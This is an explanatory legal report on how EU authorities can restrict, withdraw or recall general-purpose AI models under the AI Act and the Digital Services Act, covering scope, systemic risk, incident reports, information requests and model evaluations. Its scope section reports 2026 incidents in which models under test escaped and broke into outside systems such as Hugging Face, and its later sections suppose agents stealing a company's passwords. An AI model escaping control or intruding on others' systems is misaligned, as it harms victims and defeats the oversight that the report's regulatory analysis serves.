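# EU powers to restrict, withdraw or recall general-purpose AI models in a crisis

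## The laws, the authorities and the available orders

General-purpose AI models, such as the large language models behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, can perform a wide range of distinct tasks, and companies can build them into many different products. The European Union regulates both the models and the products that run on them through the AI Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689. When a model causes serious harm, or seems about to, the European Commission (the EU's executive body) can request that the company behind it restrict its supply, withdraw it or recall it. In urgent cases the Commission can also order provisional measures. Public authorities can also act against individual products that run on the model. Where a very large online platform plays a part, the Commission has separate crisis powers under the Digital Services Act, Regulation (EU) 2022/2065, the EU's main law on online services.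 A platform or search engine counts as very large once the Commission has designated it as having at least 45 million monthly users in the EU.

The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, amended the AI Act with effect from 27 July 2026. Among other changes, it postponed the rules for high-risk AI systems and widened the European Commission's competence over AI systems. It did not change Article 93, the provision on restricting, withdrawing or recalling a model, and the Commission's *Article 93* page shows no amended passages.

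### Models and AI systems

The European Commission's *Article 3* page distinguishes models from AI systems. An AI system is a machine-based system that operates with some degree of autonomy and infers from its input how to generate outputs such as predictions, content, recommendations or decisions. A model is a component of such a system. Under recital 97 of the Act, a model becomes part of an AI system when someone adds further components, such as a user interface. The Commission applies the same test to AI agents, which typically contain a general-purpose model and are AI systems because they usually have some form of interface.

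Suppose a developer trains a large language model and sells access to it through an application programming interface (API), which lets other companies' software send text to the model and receive answers. The product is the model, and the developer is its provider, the Act's term for whoever develops a model or system and places it on the market under its own name. The developer also runs a public chatbot on the model. The chatbot is an AI system, and the developer is its provider too. A medical software company pays for the API and builds a tool that summarises patient records for hospitals. That tool is a separate AI system, and the software company is its provider. A hospital that uses the tool under its own authority is a deployer.

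One model thus supports two products, and three different answers follow to the question of who may act:

- Only the Commission can supervise and enforce the rules on the model itself. Article 88, which activemind.legal's *Article 88* page reproduces, gives it exclusive powers.
- The Commission's AI Office is also exclusively competent for the chatbot, because the same company developed both the model and the system. The rule stands on the European Commission's *Article 75* page.
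- A national authority supervises the hospital tool, because a different company built it. This might hold even if the developer had made the tool itself, since Article 75 exempts AI systems related to products under certain EU product laws, and those laws cover medical devices.

The division matters most when nobody yet knows where the fault lies. If the tool suggests dangerous drug doses because the software company wrote poor instructions for the model, the national authority can deal with the problem and the Commission has no reason to act against the model. If the fault is in the model, a national order against the tool protects the hospitals but leaves the chatbot and every other product on the API running. The national authority cannot order the developer to change the model, but under Article 88 it can ask the Commission to use its powers where that is necessary and proportionate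 for the authority's own work.

If an order against the model leads the developer to shut down the API, the hospital tool stops working, even in hospitals that had no trouble with it. But if the software company were running a downloaded copy of the model on its own servers, the shutdown would not affect the tool, and the national authority would still have to act.

### Models with systemic risk

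All providers of general-purpose models must document certain information, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of their training content. Providers of the most capable models have further duties on systemic risk. Article 3 defines systemic risk as a risk specific to "high-impact capabilities", meaning capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. The risk must also be able to spread at scale along the value chain and have a significant impact on the EU market, either because of the models' reach or because of actual or reasonably foreseeable harm to health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole.

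Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* reports that the Commission expects these providers to address risks including chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear incidents, loss of control, cyber offence and harmful manipulation. The European Commission lists evaluating models, reporting serious incidents and ensuring adequate cybersecurity among their duties. An emergency that leads the Commission to consider a recall would most likely involve a model in this class, although Article 93 does not limit recall requests to it.

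### The authorities

The **European Commission** decides on measures against models, and its **AI Office** does the practical work of supervision. The AI Office is part of the Commission and has no legal personality. Under Article 3, every reference to the AI Office in the Act counts as a reference to the Commission. If the AI Office opens talks with a provider and the Commission later issues a request, the provider is therefore dealing with the same institution.

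How much the AI Office can do in an emergency also depends on its staff. *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* (Christoph, 2026) describes the unit for models with systemic risk as small, and the pool of outside evaluators able to assess frontier models as even smaller. It cites a report by the organisation Pour Demain, which recommended at least 160 staff to supervise general-purpose models by 2030. The Digital Omnibus has since added a paragraph to the Act that entitles the AI Office to adequate resources, subject to the EU's normal budget procedure.

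The **AI Board** consists of one representative from each member state. It advises the Commission and the member states on how to apply the Act, but it cannot order a provider to do anything. The **scientific panel** consists of independent experts who advise the AI Office and can send it a "qualified alert", a formal warning about a possible systemic risk. The Commission can also appoint panel members to evaluate a model on its behalf. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), which contains the procedural rules for evaluations and for proceedings against model providers, allows it to do so without first publishing a call for candidates.

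**Market surveillance authorities** are national bodies that check products on the market. Under the AI Act, they supervise the AI systems that the Act does not assign to the AI Office and can order those systems off the market. The European Data Protection Supervisor oversees the AI systems that the EU's own institutions use.

The **European Board for Digital Services** was set up under the Digital Services Act and has no role under the AI Act. It brings together the national regulators for online services, and the Commission chairs it. The Commission can adopt a crisis decision under Article 36 of the Digital Services Act only on the Board's recommendation.

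### Restriction, withdrawal and recall

Under Article 93, the Commission may request that a provider "restrict the making available on the market, withdraw or recall the model", but the Act explains only part of this phrase.

The definition of "making available on the market" expressly covers models. The term means supplying a model or system for distribution or use on the EU market in the course of a commercial activity, whether for payment or free of charge. A restriction is therefore a limit on that supply. The developer in the example could stop selling API access to customers whose identity it has not checked, switch off a dangerous function such as the ability to run code, or go back to supplying an older version.

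For withdrawal and recall, Article 3 has definitions, but only for AI systems:

- "Withdrawal of an AI system" is any measure that aims to prevent a system in the supply chain from reaching the market. In plain terms, further supply stops.
- "Recall of an AI system" is any measure that aims to get a system back from deployers, take it out of service or disable its use. It concerns products that users already have.

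No definition covers the withdrawal or recall of a model. The Digital Omnibus did not add one, since its only changes to Article 3 concern safety components and the size of companies. The natural solution is to apply the definitions for AI systems by analogy, and nothing in Article 93 conflicts with this, but several points remain open.

Withdrawal is hard to distinguish from recall when a model runs on the provider's own servers. API customers never receive a copy of the model, and every answer is a new act of supply. Cutting off existing customers therefore both stops further supply and disables the model's use. The provider could argue that a request to "withdraw" the model only obliges it to turn away new customers. Stating in the request whether existing customers lose access would avoid that argument.

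It is also unclear how far down the supply chain a recall goes. The definition for systems refers to deployers, but a model's direct customers are often companies that build their own products on it, which the Act calls downstream providers. In the example, a recall could require the developer to cut off the medical software company, or to ensure that hospitals stop using the company's tool, which the developer does not control.

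Some providers publish their model's weights, the numerical values that a model learns in training. Anyone who has downloaded them can run the model without the provider. The provider can take down the download page and ask users to delete their copies, but it cannot make them do so. The definition of recall for systems covers any measure aiming at return or disablement, whether or not it succeeds. Under that definition, a provider might comply fully with a recall while the model remains in use.

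The Implementing Regulation uses different wording for interim measures, under which the Commission may order measures including preventing a model from being made available on the market. This is clearer than "withdraw" because the Act defines "making available on the market" for models. The wording does not mention recall, though "including" leaves room for other measures.

### When the rules began to apply

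The AI Act entered into force on 1 August 2024, but its parts apply from different dates, set out in Article 113 (reproduced on ai-act-law.eu's *Art. 113 AI Act Entry into force and application* page). Chapter V, which contains the obligations for providers of general-purpose models, has applied since 2 August 2025. The Commission's enforcement powers over these providers are in Chapter IX, which is not among the chapters with an earlier date, so they apply from the general date of 2 August 2026. Article 101, on fines, applies from the same date.

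For a year, then, providers had legal duties that the Commission could not enforce. Christoph described informal contact before August 2026 and compulsion afterwards. Agence Europe's *AI Act obligations officially enter into force in EU* reported that providers have until 2027 to comply for models placed on the market before August 2025, and Article 111 sets the date at 2 August 2027. An official who wants to rely on an infringement therefore needs to know when the model first came onto the EU market.

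Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) lists the dates from which the Act's rules for AI systems apply. The bans on certain practices, such as social scoring, have applied since February 2025. The transparency duties, which require that chatbot users be told they are dealing with AI, have applied since 2 August 2026. The requirements for high-risk systems apply from 2 December 2027 in areas such as recruitment, education and critical infrastructure, and from 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. If the hospital tool is a medical device, an authority cannot base an order against it on the high-risk requirements before August 2028.

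The Digital Services Act has been in use for longer, and its duties for very large platforms have applied since August 2023. Help Net Security reports that in January 2026 the Commission used the Act to open a formal investigation into X over manipulated sexual images from Grok, the platform's generative AI tool. This was an ordinary investigation, not a crisis decision under Article 36.

### The four routes

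The routes differ in whom they address and what kind of act the authority adopts. Article 93 provides for a request, while an interim measure is an order that the Commission issues by decision. A measure against an AI system can come from the AI Office or a national authority, depending on who built the system and what it is for. A crisis decision under the Digital Services Act concerns the platform's service, so it affects a model only where that service uses the model or spreads its output. The platform also chooses the specific measures.

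| Route | Who decides | Against whom | Available measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Request under Article 93 of the AI Act | The Commission, with the AI Office doing the preparatory work | The provider of a general-purpose AI model | Steps to comply with the provider's obligations under Articles 53 and 54; mitigation of a systemic risk, if an evaluation has raised serious and substantiated concern; restriction, withdrawal or recall of the model |
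| Interim measure under Article 5(3) of Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755 | The Commission | The provider of a general-purpose AI model | Provisional measures on grounds of urgency and an apparent infringement, including a ban on making the model available on the market |
| Measure against an AI system under the AI Act | The AI Office for the systems that Article 75 assigns to it; national market surveillance authorities for most others | The provider of the system and, in some cases, its deployer | Corrective action; a ban or restriction on supplying the system or putting it into service; withdrawal or recall of the system |
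| Crisis decision under Article 36 of the Digital Services Act | The Commission, on the recommendation of the European Board for Digital Services | The provider of a very large online platform or search engine | An assessment of how the service contributes to the threat; effective and proportionate measures against that contribution, which the provider selects; reports to the Commission |

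## Checking that the AI Act covers the model and the incident

Before acting against a model under the AI Act, an official needs to check whether the provider has placed it on the EU market. If not, the Act's rules for models generally do not apply. The official then needs to know whether the model carries systemic risk and when it came onto the market, because these facts determine which duties exist and from what date. They also need to identify the provider, because the Commission should address any request to that company.

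### Supply on the EU market

The Act applies to providers that place general-purpose models on the EU market, wherever they are based (Article 2(1), reproduced as amended on the page *Article 2 Scope*). It therefore covers a Californian developer once it supplies a model in the EU, but not a European developer that sells its model only in Asia.

The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025) explain how the Commission reads this condition, but they do not bind the courts. According to a summary by the law firm Paul, Weiss, a developer can place a model on the market through an API, a cloud service, a website, a mobile app, a software package or a physical copy. A developer that wants to stay outside the EU market must clearly and unequivocally rule out distribution there. If another company still builds the model into a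 product and sells it in the EU, that company becomes the model's provider.

The guidelines also help when it is unclear whether a model is general-purpose. The usual signs are that the developer used more than 10^23 floating-point operations (FLOP, the arithmetic steps of a computation) to train it, and that it can generate text, speech, or images or video from text. These signs are not conclusive. A model that can only sharpen images falls outside the definition, however much computing power was used to train it.

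### Models that escape during testing

Article 2(8) excludes from the AI Act "any research, testing or development activity" that takes place before a model reaches the market, but this exclusion does not cover testing in real-world conditions. The provision came into dispute in 2026, after models that OpenAI and Anthropic were testing broke into the systems of outside organisations, including Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models.

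Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) sets out the two positions, and Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026) reproduces the main quotations. Barry Scannell, a partner at the law firm William Fry, said that the Act "very clearly doesn't apply to the development and testing activity". He thought it a stretch to say a company had put an agent into service when the agent had escaped from a test. *The OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident*, by the German think tank cep, similarly concludes that the incident probably falls outside the Act's reporting rules.

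A Commission official disagreed, telling Euronews that the Commission would not enforce the Act during testing, but that the Act becomes enforceable if a model escapes and "has an impact on the EU market". The official thought the Hugging Face incident met this test. The platform operates worldwide, and the incident affected customers in the EU. The official spoke anonymously, so the statement is weaker evidence of the Commission's legal position than a decision or a published guideline. On a related question, the Commission told Soares on the record that the duties on systemic risk apply to a model "from the start of its large pre-training run until its retirement" (*Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough*, 2026).

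For a model that the developer has never released or used for anything but testing, the text supports Scannell's view. Under Article 2(1), the Act applies only if the model is placed on the market, which means first supplied in the course of a commercial activity. A developer whose model escapes has not supplied it to anyone. Article 3(63) also excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they are placed on the market from the definition of a general-purpose model, and under recital 97 the duties of model providers begin with that placement. The Act uses the words "impact on the Union market" in its definition of systemic risk, but Article 2 does not make such an impact a separate reason to apply the Act.

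Two other provisions look more promising for the Commission than they are:

- Real-world testing falls outside the exclusion, and an escaped model certainly acts on the real world. But Article 3 defines such testing as a temporary trial of an AI system for its intended purpose, which gathers data and checks whether the system meets the Act's requirements. A bank that tries out an unreleased credit-scoring tool on real applicants fits this definition. A break-in that nobody planned does not.
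- Under Article 2(1)(c), the Act covers foreign providers and deployers of an AI system if the system's output "is used in the Union". This rule mentions systems and not models. Since an AI agent is a system, the Commission could still try to rely on it, but recital 22 refers to output that is intended for use in the EU.

The Commission's better argument is that some duties begin before release. Article 52 requires providers to notify the Commission as soon as they know that a model will reach the threshold for systemic risk, which may be before training has finished. Under the guidelines, a model's lifecycle begins with the large pre-training run, the main stage of training, in which the model acquires its general capabilities. The code of practice for general-purpose models, which OpenAI and Anthropic have signed, also covers risk assessment during development. All this is hard to reconcile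 with the claim that nothing before the release date matters.

One way to reconcile the provisions is to apply the Act only once a model is released in the EU, but then let the Commission examine the model's whole lifecycle, including the period before release. If a developer lost control of a model during testing in July and started selling it in the EU in October, the Commission could examine how the developer assessed and contained the risk in July. If the developer abandoned the model instead, the Act would give the Commission little basis to act. This reading would not satisfy the official who spoke to Euronews, because it leaves out harm caused by a model that never reaches the market.

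The dispute does not arise if the developer was already selling the model when the test went wrong, because Article 2(8) covers only testing before a model is placed on the market. The guidelines treat later development of a model as part of the same lifecycle, so an experimental version may legally belong to a model that is already on sale. An official should therefore ask which pre-training run the escaped version came from, and whether customers in the EU could already use another version from the same run.

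No court has ruled on these questions. Gianmarco Gori, a legal researcher at the Vrije Universiteit Brussel, told Soares there was no clear consensus on the AI Office's powers over unreleased models. Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI* says the Commission's broad reading could lead to its first legal clashes with the companies.

### Models used only inside the company

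Before offering a model to customers, a company may use it internally for months, for example to write code or help develop the next model. Whether this use brings the model under the Act has to be considered separately from whether testing does. *Internal Deployment in the EU AI Act* (Pistillo, 2025), an unreviewed pre-print from the research organisation Apollo Research, sets out the arguments on both sides.

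The main argument for covering such models has three steps:

1. "Putting into service" an AI system includes supplying it "for own use in the Union". A company that gives its own staff in the EU a finished tool may therefore have put that tool into service.
2. To be useful for most internal work, a model needs an interface, access to files and permission to run programs. With these additions it becomes part of an AI system.
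3. Under recital 97, when a provider builds its own model into its own system and puts the system into service, the model counts as placed on the market.

On this view, Article 2(8) exempts only the period before any use, internal or external. Pistillo adds that under the opposite reading, the Act would oddly cover internal systems built on weaker, specialised models but not those built on the most capable ones.

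Recital 97 also contains the best argument against coverage. The duties for models do not apply where a company uses its own model for purely internal processes that are not essential for providing a product or service to others and that do not affect people's rights. The Commission's guidelines use the same distinction. A model that drafts office memos would not be covered, while one that runs the safety filter on a public chatbot probably would be, because the chatbot depends on it. A model that writes much of the company's software is harder to classify. Pistillo also considers a broader argument, that any business use of a model counts as placing it on the market, but concedes that this would erase most of the difference between placing a product on the market and putting it into service.

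If only staff in San Francisco use the model, the company has not supplied it for its own use in the EU. Pistillo suggests that the rule on output might still apply if those staff send the results to colleagues in Europe who use them, though that rule covers systems, not models.

A company could also invoke Article 2(6), which exempts models and systems developed and put into service for the sole purpose of scientific research and development. Recital 25 distinguishes this from product-oriented research, and Pistillo borrows a similar distinction from EU chemicals law, where scientific research means small-scale work under controlled conditions. A small model that researchers train to study how deception arises would qualify, but a general-purpose model that speeds up the development of the company's next product would not, because it serves more than one purpose. Pistillo acknowledges that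 the comparison with chemicals law has limits, since research has a broader meaning in EU data protection law and some scientific projects are very large.

For the 2026 incidents, the official therefore needs to know what else the company was doing with the model at the time. If the model existed only in a test environment, the case for applying the testing exclusion is strongest. If employees in the EU were already using it for their daily work, the Commission can reasonably argue that the Act applied.

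If the model has not reached the market in any of these ways, a restriction or withdrawal would also have little effect, because there is no supply in the EU to stop. Brando Benifei, one of the European Parliament's lead negotiators on the Act, told Soares that the powers cover dangerous models "placed on the EU market". Other laws still apply. Article 2(8) itself requires companies to follow EU law when conducting their tests, and national authorities can investigate a break-in under criminal law. Victims might claim compensation under product liability rules, but Gori pointed out that a manufacturer can argue that it lost control of the product against its will.

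### Models with systemic risk

Once the official knows that the Act applies, the next step is to find out which duties the provider has. Under Article 51, a model carries systemic risk if it has high-impact capabilities, or if the Commission decides that its capabilities or impact are equivalent. A model is presumed to have high-impact capabilities if its training used more than 10^25 FLOP in total (Article 51(2)). That threshold is a hundred times the one in the guidelines for recognising a general-purpose model.

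The provider must notify the Commission without delay, and no later than two weeks after the model meets the condition or the provider learns that it will. The guidelines advise providers to estimate the total before the large pre-training run begins. If a developer decides on 1 March to carry out a run that will exceed the threshold, it must notify the Commission by 15 March, even if it plans to release the model only in the autumn.

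The provider can use the notification to argue that its model exceptionally poses no systemic risk despite meeting the condition. It has to supply the evidence, such as actual or forecast benchmark results. According to Paul, Weiss, the guidelines do not accept safeguards alone as a reason, so a model that could help someone build a weapon keeps its classification even if the provider has trained it to refuse such requests. If the Commission finds the arguments insufficient, it rejects them and the classification stands.

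The Commission can designate a model as presenting systemic risk if the model is dangerous despite never reaching 10^25 FLOP, or if the provider fails to notify the Commission. It can do this on its own initiative or after a qualified alert from the scientific panel. It applies the criteria in Annex XIII, which include the model's number of parameters, training data, benchmark performance and number of users. A model is presumed to have a high impact on the market if at least 10,000 registered business users in the EU have access to it.

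Article 52 sets no deadline for designating a model, so the Commission can move as quickly as its evidence allows, but it does not have to decide within days. The provider of a designated model must wait at least six months before requesting a reassessment, and must give objective, detailed and new reasons. If the Commission keeps the designation, the provider must wait another six months before asking again.

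If the model does not carry systemic risk, the provider has only the basic duties that apply to every general-purpose model. A Commission case based on a breach of the further duties in Article 55 would fail, even if the model has caused harm.

### The date of placement

Providers of models placed on the market before 2 August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to comply, so two models with the same fault can be in different legal positions in October 2026. A provider that has not assessed the systemic risks of a newer model is already in breach, while the provider of an older model still has ten months to complete that assessment.

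The guidelines add that providers do not have to retrain older models, or remove what those models learned from particular data, if this is impossible or would be a disproportionate burden.

The deadline can be unclear when a provider updates an old model. Suppose a provider did the large pre-training run in 2024, launched the model in the EU in May 2025 and released a much improved version in June 2026. Under the guidelines, later development is part of the same lifecycle, so the provider could argue that the new version is still the old model and benefits from the longer deadline. It could not argue this if it had done a new pre-training run for the 2026 version. The product name does not determine whether the model is new, since a company can keep the old name for a new model or rename an old one.

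The Act covers the model during the transition period, but the provider's duties do not apply until the period ends. Until then, the Commission cannot base an order on a breach of those duties. Whether it can request a restriction for another reason depends on the wording of Article 93.

### Modified models

Many companies adapt a model before using it, usually by fine-tuning (training it further on a smaller dataset). According to Paul, Weiss, the guidelines treat whoever modifies a model as the provider of a new one only if the modification significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The indicative test is whether the modification took more than a third of the computing power used to train the original.

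If the developer in the earlier example used 6 × 10^25 FLOP to train its model, the medical software company would meet that test only if it used more than 2 × 10^25 FLOP to modify the model. Fine-tuning a model on hospital records takes a tiny fraction of this, so the developer remains the model's provider. A modifier that cannot be expected to know the original figure can instead use a threshold of a third of 10^25 FLOP for a model with systemic risk, or a third of 10^23 FLOP for any other. The Commission expects that few modifications currently reach these thresholds.

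A modifier that does become a provider has duties only for its modification. The Commission should therefore address the original developer about a fault in the underlying model, and the modifier about a fault that the modification introduced.

The compute test works poorly when someone removes a model's safety training, which takes very little computing power and can leave a model that helps with attacks the original would have refused to assist. Because the one-third figure is only an indication, the Commission could still argue that the removal changes the systemic risk significantly. Even then, the person who modified the model is a provider only if they supply the altered version in the course of a commercial activity. An anonymous hobbyist who uploads it may not meet that condition, so the version that causes the harm might have no provider.

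### Models with openly published weights

The Act still covers a model after its weights are published, although publication limits what a recall can achieve. The developer remains the provider even if another company hosts the files. Article 2(12) exempts many open-source AI systems, but it does not mention models.

Under Articles 53(2) and 54(6), providers of open-source models need not prepare technical documentation, and those outside the EU need not appoint a representative there. They still have duties on copyright and training content. According to Paul, Weiss, the guidelines reserve these exemptions for models that anyone can obtain for free and use or modify without restriction, apart from conditions such as naming the author. A model whose licence forbids commercial use would not qualify. Models with systemic risk do not qualify under any licence.

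*Beware! The AI Act Can Also Apply to Your AI Research Practices* (2025) warns that academic researchers who publish models alongside their papers, on platforms such as GitHub or Hugging Face, may also be liable under the Act. They could invoke the research exemption in Article 2(6), but a public release makes it harder to show that research was the model's sole purpose.

### National security

Under Article 2(3), the AI Act does not affect the member states' competences over national security. It also does not apply to AI systems that are on the market or in use exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. This exclusion depends on the purpose, so it applies even when a private company carries out the activity.

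This exclusion refers to AI systems but not to models. If a provider sells the same model to banks and to a defence ministry, the ministry's military system is outside the Act, but the model remains within it. The provider therefore cannot avoid a request to restrict the model by pointing to its military customer. But if the request would also cut off the ministry, the member state could object that the Commission was interfering with its national security. The Commission could avoid that conflict by exempting supply to the ministry.

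A model that a company builds for an army and supplies to nobody else is a harder case, because the company has supplied it commercially and no express exclusion covers it. The member state would have to rely on the general protection of its competences. Its argument would be strong, since recalling the model would disable a system that the Act does not regulate.

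## Establishing what happened: incident reports, alerts, information requests and evaluations

Once an official knows that the AI Act covers a model, they need evidence of what the model did, what caused it and whether it could happen again. The provider holds most of this evidence: the logs of its agents' actions, the results of its safety tests and the model itself. The Commission can rely on the provider's incident reports, ask the provider questions or test the model. It can start on the day it hears of a problem, because it does not have to open formal proceedings first (Article 5(2) of Implementing Regulation 2026/1755).

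### Incident reports

Article 55 requires providers of models with systemic risk to report serious incidents and possible corrective measures "without undue delay" to the AI Office and, where appropriate, to national authorities. Article 3 defines a serious incident by its consequences: a death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, serious harm to property or the environment, or a breach of EU rules that protect fundamental rights. A break-in does not automatically meet this definition. If AI agents copy a company's passwords and do nothing further with them, the provider could argue that the harm to property was not serious.

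The Act does not say how many days amount to an undue delay. The code of practice for general-purpose models does, for the companies that have signed it, and it names cyberattacks expressly. Its deadlines for the first report run from the day the provider becomes aware of its model's involvement:

- 2 days for a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure
- 5 days for a serious cybersecurity breach, including a cyberattack or the copying of the model's weights out of the company
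- 10 days for a death
- 15 days for serious harm to health, property or the environment, or a breach of rules that protect fundamental rights

The same deadlines apply if the provider has good reason to suspect, but has not confirmed, that its model caused the harm. The provider must submit an updated report at least every four weeks until the incident is resolved, and a final report within 60 days after that.

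Suppose agents break into a logistics company on 1 March, and the provider discovers on 20 March that they were running on its model. The first report is due by 25 March, more than three weeks after the attack. If the incident is still unresolved, the provider must send an update by 22 April. If it resolves the incident on 30 April, the final report is due by 29 June. A provider that monitors its agents poorly notices the problem later and so has longer to report. The Commission could still object to the poor monitoring, since providers of these models must assess and mitigate systemic risks.

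The code is voluntary. Tech Policy Press' *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* lists Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI among the signatories, while X signed only the chapter on safety and security, which contains the reporting deadlines. Meta did not sign, so if it reported a cyberattack after eight days, the Commission would have to show that eight days was an undue delay under Article 55. If a signatory missed a deadline, a breach of Article 55 would be much easier to argue, though missing the deadline is not in itself a breach of the Act.

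### Reports from other people

The Commission can also learn of a problem from someone other than the provider. In *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements*, the European Commission announced a secure tool for whistleblowers who work with providers of models or AI systems, and a channel for downstream providers. Under Article 89(2), downstream providers can lodge a complaint that the model's provider has infringed the Act. Mondaq points out that a well-supported complaint can give the AI Office the factual basis for an inquiry.

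In the earlier example, the medical software company might notice before the developer does that the model has started to suggest dangerous doses. It could send the AI Office the model's answers and the dates it received them. But it could not explain what had changed inside the model, so the AI Office would still need information from the developer.

### Alerts from the scientific panel

Only the scientific panel can issue a qualified alert. Under Article 90, reproduced on Mishcon de Reya's *Article 90 Alerts of Systemic Risks by the Scientific Panel* page, the panel needs reason to suspect that a model poses a "concrete identifiable risk at Union level" or meets the conditions for classification as a model with systemic risk. The alert must give reasons, describe the relevant facts and name a point of contact at the provider.

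Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/454 sets the panel's working rules. According to its recitals (reproduced in Springlex, 2025), an alert should need the support of at least a simple majority of the panel's members because it can have serious implications for a provider. The panel has 60 members, so at least 31 must agree. The panel then sends the alert and the evidence to the AI Office through a secure interface.

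An alert does not restrict the model. After informing the AI Board, the Commission may use its investigative powers to assess the matter, but Article 90 does not require it to do so or set a deadline for a decision. An alert is useful in practice because Article 92 lists it as an occasion for evaluating a model. If the panel suspects a risk but lacks the facts, it can ask the Commission to request information from the provider. The panel must give good reasons and need the information for its own tasks.

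A vote can take time, since the members are not full-time officials. According to the European Commission's *AI scientific panel* page, most of them work in academia, and others for public bodies, independent research organisations or civil society. The Commission can request information or evaluate a model on its own initiative, without waiting for a vote.

### Information requests

Under Article 91, the Commission can ask for the documents a provider must draw up under Articles 53 and 55, and any other information it needs to assess the provider's compliance with the Act. According to the European Commission's *Article 91* page, the request must state its legal basis and purpose, specify the information required, set a deadline and mention the fines for incorrect, incomplete or misleading answers. The AI Office may choose to hold a structured dialogue with the provider first.

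The purpose of an information request must be to assess compliance, so each question should relate to one of the provider's duties. For example, a question about which agents have left their test environment since May relates to the duties to report serious incidents and to keep the model secure. A general question about the company's plans for the next decade would be harder to justify.

#### Simple requests and formal decisions

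EU competition law distinguishes between a simple request, which a company may decline to answer, and a request by formal decision, which it must answer. According to Mondaq, the AI Act makes the same distinction for the AI systems that the AI Office supervises under Article 75. A company that answers a simple request can still face a fine if its answer is incorrect or misleading.

Article 91 makes no such distinction for models. The provider "shall supply the information requested", so a reply is always mandatory. However, Mätzler reports in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that the AI Office titled its first requests to model providers "Simple request for information". A provider might argue that this title made the reply voluntary. The text of the Act goes against that argument, but the AI Office could prevent it by stating in each request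 that the provider must reply.

A provider that ignores a request or gives a misleading answer can be fined up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Christoph gives a lower maximum of 1% or €7.5 million. Those figures match Article 99(5), which covers false information about AI systems, but Article 101 governs fines for model providers.

#### Deadlines for the reply

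The Commission sets the deadline for each request, and the Act sets no minimum or maximum. Article 13 of the Commission's Implementing Regulation 2026/1755 requires it to consider all the interests concerned, including the provider's right to be heard and the needs of the investigation. A provider that wants more time must give its reasons before the deadline expires. The Commission can refuse if an extension would harm the investigation.

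Two technical rules can cause delays in an emergency. Deadlines start on the next working day, so if the Commission sends a request on a Friday and allows three days, the provider has until the end of Wednesday. Digital documents also count as received only on the day the Commission acknowledges them. They do not count as received if the file is unusable or contains malware, or if the Commission cannot verify the electronic signature. The Commission must then let the sender correct the problem within a reasonable time.

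The Implementing Regulation also lets the Commission request information in real time or close to it, through an API or similar means. The Commission decides how and for how long the provider shares the data. During an ongoing attack, it could, for example, ask for a running count of the agents the provider has not yet stopped.

Article 91 does not allow the Commission to inspect a model provider's premises or interview its staff. Mondaq notes that the Commission has both powers over the AI systems it supervises under Article 75. An inspection concerning the provider's chatbot might therefore reveal facts about the underlying model, but the chatbot would have to be a genuine subject of the investigation.

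### Evaluations

An evaluation is a test of the model by the AI Office or independent experts. According to the European Commission's *Article 92* page, its purpose can be to assess the provider's compliance or to investigate EU-level risks from a model with systemic risk. To assess compliance, the AI Office can evaluate the model only if the information it gathered under Article 91 is insufficient. To investigate systemic risk, it does not have to gather information first. Such an investigation typically follows a qualified alert but does not require one. Because testing can start sooner on this second ground, the AI Office should rely on it in an emergency if the model is classified as having systemic risk.

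The AI Office must consult the AI Board before any evaluation. The Board cannot veto an evaluation, and Article 92 sets no deadline for its advice. The Board's regular meetings are too far apart for an emergency. It met on 18 November 2026 and planned to meet again in early March, according to Uuk (2026) in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*. Article 92 does not require the consultation to take place at a regular meeting, so the AI Office could call an extra meeting or consult the members in writing.

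#### Access to the model

Article 92 allows the Commission to request access through APIs or "further appropriate technical means and tools, including source code". The Implementing Regulation lists what this can include:

- Internal access, which lets evaluators use the model as the provider's employees do. Employees may have versions without the filters that customers encounter.
- The source code and the model weights. With the weights, evaluators could retrain the model to see what it can do without its safety training.
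- The infrastructure on which the provider hosts the model.
- The ability to inspect and change the system's state while the model is running.

The Act itself names source code only as one example of appropriate means, so a provider's objection that it does not mention weights looks weak. A better defence is that the access must suit the purpose of the evaluation. If the Commission only wants to know whether a public API gives out instructions for making weapons, it does not need the weights.

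The Commission requests access by decision. Blue Note Logic's *Power to conduct evaluations* page reproduces the rule that the request must state its reasons, the time limit and the fines for refusing access. The decision must also describe the technical means, and it can set minimum requirements for speed and capacity. An evaluator may need to run thousands of attempts at the same task, which a slow connection would make impractical. The Commission can also make the provider switch off any logging of the evaluators' activity, as far as the integrity and confidentiality of the evaluation require. Otherwise the provider could see the test questions and prepare the model for them.

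#### Outside experts

The Commission can appoint members of the scientific panel directly, publish a call for candidates, choose from a standing list drawn up after such a call, or use a public procurement procedure. To act quickly in an emergency, it would need to have the list ready beforehand or rely on the panel.

The Commission must consider whether the experts are independent of the provider. It looks at ownership, management and staff, and at contracts with this or any other provider over at least the previous 12 months. This can considerably reduce the choice of experts, because the organisations most experienced in testing advanced models have often worked for the companies that develop them. Such a contract does not automatically exclude an expert. The provider can object to an appointment but cannot block it.

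The experts must also have adequate security arrangements before they see confidential material. Finding someone with both the technical skill and a secure place to work with a model's weights could take longer than formally appointing them.

#### What an evaluation can prove

Testing a model shows what it can do under test conditions, but it cannot establish what the model did during an incident. If agents attacked a company in July, a test in September might show that the model can carry out such an attack and sometimes does so without instructions. To prove that it did so in July, the Commission would need the provider's logs, which it can request under Article 91, and probably the victim's records. The Commission must also test the version involved in the incident. If an experimental model escaped, tests on the version that customers use may reveal little about the cause.

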